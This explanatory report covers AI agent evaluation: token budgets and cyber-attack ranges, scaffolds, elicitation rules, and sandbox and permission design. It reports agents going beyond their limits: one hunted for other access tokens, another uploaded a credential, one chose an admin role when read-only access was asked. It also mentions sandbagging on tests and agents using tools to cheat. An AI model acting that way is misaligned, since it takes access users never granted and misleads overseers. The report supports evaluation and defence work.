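The length of a task largely determines the token budget at which results improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task with the time a skilled person would take, for 78 security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. By this measure, longer tasks needed more tokens. As a rough guide, AISI puts a task that takes a person a minute at thousands of tokens, an hour's work at millions and a week's work at billions. AISI describes the relationship as roughly proportional,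 but these figures grow faster than human time does, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This matters for safety because testers most want to know about long, complicated attacks, which are also the tasks most likely to be recorded as failures under a small budget.

### Tests with 10 to 50 times the usual budget

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for long runs because larger token budgets mostly raised costs without improving results. According to AISI, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors or could not plan far ahead.

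AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, found that this had changed for models released from November 2025. Each tested older and newer models on some of its private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used scaffolds that condensed earlier material so that the agent could keep working. Older models also gained from the larger budgets, but newer ones gained more. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow.

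Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models could not solve.

The long runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 per run for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. A full evaluation costs more because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. The one Jorgensen and colleagues describe, with five runs on each of 107 tasks, would cost about $5,350 per model at $10 a run.

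AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. The results also come only from security tasks, and AISI notes that METR's work on software suggests the same gains might not appear on all coding tasks.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers an explanation for the timing of this change. Tillman distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task might gain nothing from a million tokens, as Tillman believes was true of early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Tillman thinks AI companies began to overcome this limit only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because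 companies don't publish how much compute they spend on each training task.

### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI summarises results on its narrow security tasks as a time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. To compare models across years, it keeps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task. With that budget, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, it estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than this trend would suggest.

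AISI acknowledged that the small budget and a simple scaffold understated what the models could do. In July it published estimates for a larger budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and for one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon doubled every 80 days at the smaller budget, it would double every 50 days at the larger one. Over 240 days, it would grow eightfold at the smaller budget and 28-fold at the larger one. A government that relied on the smaller-budget trend would have much less time to prepare than it expected.

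The evidence for the 14-hour figure is weak. The longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours, so the estimate extends beyond anything AISI tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks are of little use for comparing the strongest models. In May, AISI had said that success rates without the small cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The July estimates used a penalised statistical fit, which can produce a figure even when nearly every attempt succeeds, but that figure depends partly on the method. The evidence that the small budget leads to a large underestimate of the horizon is much stronger than the evidence that the true value is 14 hours.

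Newer models pull ahead at large budgets for several reasons. On AISI's narrow security tasks, the inference-compute study found that later models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. The first two improvements explained most of the progress across the study's benchmarks. Despite the average improvement, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

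### Longer attacks on simulated networks

On AISI's cyber ranges, too small a token budget can stop a promising attack partway. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network described earlier, and on a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

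Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring its average to about 15.6. The operator needed no particular technical skill and only had to let the agent run longer. Anyone with enough money to pay for the extra tokens can therefore close this part of the elicitation gap, although much of the gap takes engineering effort to close.

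Results also improved with better models. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average on the corporate range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps, so more tokens had not yet made up for their limitations.

The seven-model study found no budget at which performance levelled off. Later results are more mixed. The inference-compute study reports runs on The Last Ones for five models, of which three were still improving at 100 million tokens and two had stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached a step it could not get past, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from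 advanced AI, likewise found that performance flattened at some budget for models from every release period it examined. It estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute at test time, so a large budget can partly replace a better model, but inefficiently.

Results on these ranges can go out of date quickly. The early version of Mythos Preview that AISI had in April 2026 did not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. No model in AISI's July analysis completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

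AISI has since built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for one called Zero Energy. Two months earlier, it had resumed most of the testing it had paused because agents in an earlier evaluation had acted against real people. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

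Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute. AISI had switched off the models' security safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Attacking a real company could cost quite a different amount, but the $50 estimate suggests that token prices would not be much of an obstacle.

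### Cost per success

A success rate alone gives little idea of what an attack would cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one example, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average, which many attackers could afford.

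The following invented example shows how the measure changes with the token budget. A tester attempts one task 100 times at each of three budgets, using a model that costs 25 cents per million tokens. Successful runs stop early, so the average attempt can cost less than one that uses the full budget.

| Token budget per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
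| 4 million | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| 20 million | 15 | $450 | $30 |
| 100 million | 25 | $2,000 | $80 |

With a budget of 4 million tokens, the agent rarely finishes, so the tester pays for 98 failed attempts. With 20 million, many more attempts succeed, and the cost per success falls. With 100 million, the agent solves the task more often still, but the cost per success rises because most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in cost on their difficult tasks.

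An attacker who wanted to minimize cost and could retry freely would choose the token budget with the lowest cost per success. The success rate at that budget can still understate what the model can do. In the table, it is 15%, although the model can reach 25%. If a task always takes at least 30 million tokens, an attacker limited to 20 million per attempt would never succeed, however many times they tried.

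The measure is also an average. If attempts are independent, an attacker in the first row who spends the expected $50 on 50 attempts has only a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A 95% chance would take 149 attempts, costing $149.

If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, because that would require dividing by zero. Irregular therefore asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is different from one abandoned after $2. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 3%. At $1 an attempt, a success could then cost as little as about $33.

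Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can try many targets and suffer little when they fail. It is much less useful for judging an attack on one well-guarded system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the route. There, the chance of success on the first few attempts matters more than the price. The figures also don't account for differences between test and real networks, or between the testers' tools and an attacker's, which may be better or worse.

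Prices also vary greatly between models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than the others, so its low price per run would not make it good value for the later steps. But on narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and both always succeeded. An estimate of cost per success that uses only the strongest model may therefore be far too high for easier tasks.

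### Where extra tokens help

AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. A coding agent can rerun the tests, and an agent in a security exercise can try an exploit and see whether it works. Each failure gives the agent information it can use on the next attempt.

The clearest contrast with the security tasks is HealthBench, in which a model answers medical questions and a grader compares its answers with criteria written by doctors. The model has no tools and cannot test its advice. Raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million improved the average score by only 0.3 points, and all six models' scores levelled off within the smaller budget.

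The models could improve on their first medical answers. When the researchers let them submit several answers and counted the best one, the share above the study's pass mark rose by 14 points. But the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so their final answers did not show the same gain. They seem to have had no way to identify their best answer, which fits AISI's explanation.

Models can gain more from repeated attempts when they are told whether each one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they did not. AISI also told agents in its security tests whether they had completed the task. Such feedback is more realistic for security tasks than for exam questions, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

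On coding tasks, the measured gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The inference-compute study reports little left to gain on the same two benchmarks because it starts from the largest budgets used in published tests. Going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench, and going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

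Even in security, a larger token budget does not always help an agent that runs out. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. It may have been using its tokens unproductively. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) compared ten agents on ten capture-the-flag challenges and found that the agents using the most tokens were not reliably the most successful. Because this study compared different models, it does not contradict AISI's finding that the same model often does better with a larger budget.

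*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, which tests offensive skills, rose with spending, while agents that spent more on a test of defensive investigation did not necessarily score higher. If this pattern holds on other benchmarks, larger budgets could help attackers more than the people investigating attacks, but one defensive benchmark is thin evidence of that.

Testers can look for the point where extra tokens stop helping. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. Shorter tests may answer some questions with fewer tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve. Those tasks matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities.

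None of these experiments cleanly separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and AISI and Irregular said in their March study that they could not do so precisely. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters. But no model could have used 50 million tokens unless the scaffold summarised old material and kept the run going, and a different way of doing this might have changed the curve.

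## Which scaffold a safety evaluation should use

A score depends on the scaffold and the token budget as well as the model, so testers have to choose a setup that fits what they want to know before they start. A company about to sell an agent may want to know how it will behave for ordinary customers. A government worried about cyberattacks may want to know the most that a skilled, well-funded person could get the same model to do. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing typical use in the scaffold that people will use, and testing maximum capability by running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

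The invented figures below show one model's success rate on 100 security tasks in three scaffolds, with two token budgets.

| Scaffold | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own product | 22% | 30% |
| Plain loop | 20% | 41% |
| Scaffold tuned for security work | 35% | 58% |

If customers use the company's product with a limit of 2 million tokens, the success rate in ordinary use is 22%. An attacker can pick any scaffold and pay for more tokens, so the best available estimate of maximum capability is 58%, and the true figure may be higher. Testers also need to test different combinations of scaffold and budget. In this example, the product beats the plain loop with the small budget but loses to it with the large one. Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence of such reversals in their data.

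A test of ordinary use has to copy the product's permission rules, its safeguards and the person who answers its approval prompts, as well as the scaffold, because all of these affect what the agent does. For example, METR ran GPT-5 in Codex with no user present, and the runs ended with reports addressed to one. A model that thousands of other companies build into their own software has no single ordinary setup, so testers can only sample the common ones.

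When the goal is instead to rank models, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that researchers should hold the scaffold and test environment fixed. They limit this advice to comparisons between models and expect companies to keep changing the scaffolds in their products. A fixed scaffold makes the ranking fairer, but the scores may be far from both how the models perform in ordinary use and the best they can do.

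### Scores that are too low or too high

Under-elicitation happens when testers fail to bring out something the model can do. It becomes a policy problem when safeguards depend on test results. A company might release a model with light protections because it tested below a danger threshold, and a month later a customer with a better scaffold might push it over that threshold.

A model can fail a task for mundane reasons. Zhu and colleagues point out that it may request the right tool but leave a stray comma in the request. A strict scaffold records a failure, while a more lenient one parses the request and continues. A provider's content filter can also block a request, and the resulting score of zero looks the same as one caused by a lack of skill.

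Developers make these mistakes too. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step and generating several answers to keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

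A score can also be too high, because taking the best of several results favours lucky ones. Suppose that k equally good scaffolds each have a true success rate p on a test of n tasks. If their errors are independent, the best of the k scores will on average be about

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c depends on k and is about 1.16 for five scaffolds. With p = 50% and n = 100, the best score averages about 56%, although no scaffold is better than 50%. If all five scaffolds attempt the same tasks, their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller.

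Tuning can also inflate scores. An engineer who keeps adjusting a scaffold until it passes a set of tasks may end up with one that works only on those tasks, a risk that Gundlach and colleagues noted for their specialised scaffolds. An inflated score could lead a company to restrict a model that poses little danger, or make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. In a test of maximum capability, overestimating a model is usually less dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads to too much caution.

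The usual remedy is to tune the agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. In the procedure METR (2024) set out, testers first run the agent on a development set and address the most important causes of failure by fixing faults, training the model or improving the scaffold. They then run the agent on the test set. If a failure there is "spurious", meaning that it does not reflect a real limit of the agent, they may repair the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected. Deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement, and a tester who wants a high or low score could stretch the definition.

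### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Independent experts wrote its chapter on these duties, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Appendix 3.2 commits companies that sign the code to using "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. It lists test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what testers can adjust.

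The appendix sets two minimum requirements, which correspond closely to the two purposes of testing. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". That context includes products the company is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models unless the company can rule out similar use of its own model.

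The first requirement depends on who the attacker is. A scenario about a lone amateur needs less elaborate scaffolding than one about a criminal group with its own engineers. A company that considered only weak attackers could meet this minimum with a weak test, although the general duty to use state-of-the-art methods should limit how weak the test can be.

For good elicitation, testers should also have the resources set out in the code. These include enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

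Even then, signatories must add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think that a change has seriously undermined their case for safety. The code's examples include new tools, more computing power at run time and new ways of building the model into products, so a test result can become outdated even if the model itself stays the same.

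Appendix 3.2 does not specify a token budget, a baseline scaffold, the number of scaffolds to try, or a test for when elicitation has gone far enough. Fixed numbers would soon go out of date because useful budgets have grown quickly, but without them a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether an evaluation was adequate.

### What company policies say

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets no rule on which scaffolds, tools or token budgets capability evaluations should use. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and regular public Risk Reports on what it finds. Anthropic says it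 can't yet give very specific detail about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

The policy is more specific about attackers. Its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. These descriptions could guide the choice of scaffold, since such a team could afford to build a good one, but the policy does not use them that way.

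The policy has a separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI systems, which applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". Two copies of the same model could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold if one has wider access.

Anthropic's published tests go further than the policy requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practices of eight developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Appendix 3.2 of the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in security tests and, in some weapons-related tests, scoring that counts a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A policy without fixed rules lets testers adopt better methods quickly, but it gives outsiders little basis for objecting if the company cuts back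 on testing.

### The UK institute's protocol

AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025, after finding that existing methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. The protocol is a checklist for researchers testing whether a change in prompts, tools or scaffold improves a model's performance.

The researchers first establish a baseline. They choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study, which can expose faults before they pay for the full experiment. They also check for leaked test data and for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks.

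The next part of the checklist covers the agent's quality. Researchers find and fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its external tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. AISI treats some of this work as a craft and expects its advice to change with experience.

Finally, the researchers record their results in a consistent format, including changes that did not improve the score, because failed attempts help them estimate the maximum. If ten serious attempts to improve a scaffold have raised the score by only a point, an eleventh seems less likely to raise it much, although a new idea still could.

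AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A tester could represent an amateur with a single agent, a simple prompt and a small budget, and a well-funded group with a team of cooperating models. The gap between their scores would suggest how much protection comes from an attacker's lack of resources. That protection may shrink as good scaffolds become free and tokens get cheaper.

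### What to disclose with a score

No single standard covers everything that testers should publish about an agent's score. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, partly applies to agents but leaves scaffold design and sandbox configuration to other guidance. Evaluators still agree on much of what readers need to know.

A safety evaluation should describe its scaffold, including the prompts and tools. Zhu and colleagues compare the instructions in two scaffolds used for similar tests, one about 200 words long and the other about 2,000, with worked examples and a planning procedure. If testers report both results only as the model's score, they credit the model with what the instruction writers contributed.

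Readers also need to know the token budget. AISI recommends publishing performance across a range of budgets, and now reports, for each budget, how reliable its agents are and how hard a task they can solve. This helps readers distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

Safeguards can hide a model's ability, because a refusal lowers the score even when the model could have done the task. The EU code requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. They must also tell the AI Office how they elicited the model, what resources the testers had and how scores differed between settings. They must supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation.

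Evaluators should also report how they checked for cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and it built an AI system to search its old transcripts for examples. In its advice on reviewing transcripts, CAISI encourages evaluators to publish their review methods along with their results.

Engineering effort is harder to report. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more work on the agent would let it solve more tasks. Testers can at least state how long they spent on the scaffold and whether the last few changes still helped.

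For the invented example above, a useful disclosure might be "41% on 100 tasks not used in development, in a plain loop with a command line and no internet access, with 50 million tokens per attempt, one attempt per task and safeguards off". A reader could then see that the result is weak evidence about a product with safeguards on and a much smaller token budget.

### The cost and danger of full elicitation

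The runs needed for full elicitation are a small expense for a leading developer, but the engineering time is harder to find. Testing five scaffolds on 100 tasks, with five attempts at each, would take 2,500 runs. That comes to about $25,000 at the $10 that AISI paid on average for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit. The same runs usually give the scores for smaller budgets too. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on tuning that covered only two models.

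Testers can save some of this effort by focusing on the cases where a mistake would matter most. Between full assessments, the EU code allows lighter tests that do not have to meet its elicitation standard. It also waives outside evaluation for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one already assessed as safe. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

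A company could instead do less elicitation and leave a wider safety margin, but it is hard to know how wide the margin should be. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. A margin is therefore most useful alongside serious elicitation, which gives testers some evidence about how much performance can still improve.

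The other objection is that elicitation can be dangerous. Testers may have to switch off a model's safeguards, give it powerful tools and build a scaffold that makes it better at attacks. In 2026, agents under test broke into real systems. A strong scaffold can also leak, as the one behind Claude Code did by accident in March. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scaffolds may need protection much as models do, because a leaked scaffold that works with many models could improve all of them.

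Testers can reduce these dangers by isolating the agent from real networks and restricting who can use the version without safeguards. The EU code requires suitable security for that version. Gundlach and colleagues suggest making a scaffold depend on tools that only the laboratory has, so that a stolen copy is less useful. Testers can also give regulators the full details and publish only the kind of scaffold, its tools, its budget and the results. This makes the work harder for other researchers to check, but it does not give attackers a ready-made tool.

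Once a model is public, attackers can experiment with scaffolds themselves, so avoiding elicitation does little to keep the model's abilities from them. This argument is weaker before release, when few people outside the company can use the model. At that stage, testers can start with narrow tools and safeguards on, and remove restrictions only after checking that the sandbox works.

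## Tool permissions and sandboxes

An agent's access can matter more than its ability. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The product of the two is a rough estimate of expected damage. If a new model fails half as often, but its owner gives it access to systems where a failure could do ten times the damage, the expected damage rises fivefold.

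According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have made failures steadily less likely, but the possible damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, a level of access it would have refused a year earlier.

### Codex's default settings

In slides on agent permissions, UT Austin distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Codex uses a sandbox to limit access and an approval policy to determine when the agent must ask.

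According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files, edit those in the workspace (the project folder and temporary folders) and run ordinary commands there without asking the user. Those commands have no network access. Codex asks before it changes a file outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the internet.

In the bug fix described earlier, a programmer with these settings would probably see no approval prompts, because every step takes place inside the project folder. Codex would have to ask before downloading a missing software package that the tests needed, or before editing a settings file in the programmer's home folder.

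The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, they also apply to any program the agent starts, so a test script can't upload a file if the agent couldn't. Codex keeps a few folders inside the workspace read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. Otherwise, the agent could damage the records a programmer needs to undo its edits, or loosen its own restrictions by editing its settings.

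The user can choose a stricter or looser setting.

| Codex setting | Files it can change | Network for its commands | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | None | Off | Before any edit, command or network use |
| Default | Those in the workspace | Off | Before going outside the workspace or online |
| Full access | Any the user's account can change | On | Never |

Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Switching off only the prompts is much less drastic, because the agent must still work within the sandbox. Cursor, another coding agent, has a default similar to Codex's. It blocks network access and prompts the user before running a command outside the sandbox.

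Most routine work fits inside a sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing cut approval prompts in its own use of Claude Code by 84%.

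Nobody checks actions inside the boundary before they run, so OpenAI recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired a stricter policy that some teams used to review actions inside the workspace. Those teams now have to write a rule for each kind of command they want a person to check.

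Claude Code's counterpart to full access is bypass mode, which skips almost all permission prompts, although Anthropic says that rules forbidding an action still apply. By November 2026, the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor had changed to auto mode, though users and administrators could choose another mode. In auto mode, an automated reviewer decides whether to allow many of the actions that would once have prompted the user.

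### Tools, rules and credentials

The most direct way to restrict an agent is to withhold a tool. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the list the model receives. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only matching requests. The scaffold enforces both kinds of rule, so unlike written instructions to the model, they apply regardless of what the conversation contains.

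Products differ in which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require user approval, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A company that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore can't make an exception for a harmless one that lists files. In Codex's newer permission profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* labels as a beta feature, the more specific file rule takes precedence. An administrator can block a documents folder and still allow access to one folder inside it. Someone who assumes that both products work the same way could leave a file exposed.

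Rules about shell commands offer weaker protection than they appear to, because they match the text of a command and there is usually more than one way to start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and advises users to use a sandbox to limit access to files and the network.

A sandbox needs to limit both files and network access. Anthropic explains that a compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, such as the keys a programmer uses to log in to servers. Without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder but can read almost the whole computer, so the network limits are the main protection for private files. That protection depends on which websites are approved, since Anthropic warns that any outgoing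 connection could leak data the agent can read.

Users can also misjudge what a sandbox covers. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont warns that the agent can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Claude Code's sandbox covers only the shell commands. When the agent opens applications and controls the screen, it acts on the user's real desktop. As of May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. An organisation that depends on the sandbox needs to change that setting so that commands fail instead.

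Sandboxes have had security flaws, and Forkast reports that in Anthropic's experience the custom-built parts were the weakest. Even a working sandbox can make things harder for a company's security staff, because their usual monitoring software can't detect what happens inside it.

Credentials need separate limits because a sandbox on a programmer's laptop can't control what happens on a remote server once the agent has logged in. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes incidents from its own records. One agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other access tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic classes the second as overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user intended, and the first fits the same description.

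The safest arrangement is to keep credentials away from the agent. The cloud version of Codex makes passwords and tokens available during setup, then removes them before the agent starts work. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's real GitHub credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a substitute. The substitute works only through a proxy, so a thief who copied it couldn't use it to log in to GitHub directly. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its changes to the agreed place, then adds the real credential.

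### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the access that the current task requires. This limits the damage from any failure, whatever the cause, which is useful because an agent might do something dangerous for quite different reasons. Anthropic lists four: overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions, or a goal of the model's own.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a failure to apply the principle. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. The role would have given access to the bills, but anyone who held it could also have shut down servers, deleted data or created new users.

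Suppose a company wants an agent to write a monthly report on its cloud spending. The table compares the access this task needs with options that would be easier to set up.

| Layer | What the report needs | An easy but excessive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One tool that fetches billing records | A full command line |
| Files | Write access to one folder | Write access to the whole computer |
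| Network | The cloud company's billing service | Any website |
| Credential | A role that can only view bills | An administrator's password |
| Approval | A person checks the report before it goes out | Standing permission to send email |

An agent with the narrow settings might still get the figures wrong, but it couldn't delete a server, whereas the broad settings would leave the company relying on the model never to make a serious mistake.

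An agent that sets up access for other people is harder to restrict, because the power to assign roles is itself dangerous. A company could limit the agent to assigning roles from a short approved list. It could also have the agent draft the change and a person apply it.

The main argument against least privilege is the work it takes. People rarely know in advance everything a task will need, and an agent that lacks one permission may stop halfway through. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Permissions are easier to choose for a routine report than for open-ended programming, where the agent may need a new tool or website every few minutes.

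### How permissions loosen in use

Users often respond to repeated interruptions by widening the agent's permissions. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who switch to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands without fully understanding them.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created at least one rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any use of a general-purpose language such as Python. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the combined share could be 48% of active users or about 24%.

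Anthropic considers a rule that allows all Python commands essentially equivalent to allowing everything. A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so a user who approves every command that begins with "python" has approved whatever the agent writes in that language. A rule that allows only the command for checking code style permits far less.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns prompts off, and that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines very different choices, since "don't ask again" may cover a single harmless command.

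The 25% figure is more worrying, but how much it matters depends on where those sessions ran. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. The figures don't show how many users followed that advice. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace manual approval with auto mode, so it had a reason to stress the flaws of manual approval.

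OpenAI found similar habits within the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts. These users worked at an AI company, so a lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't fully explain their choices.

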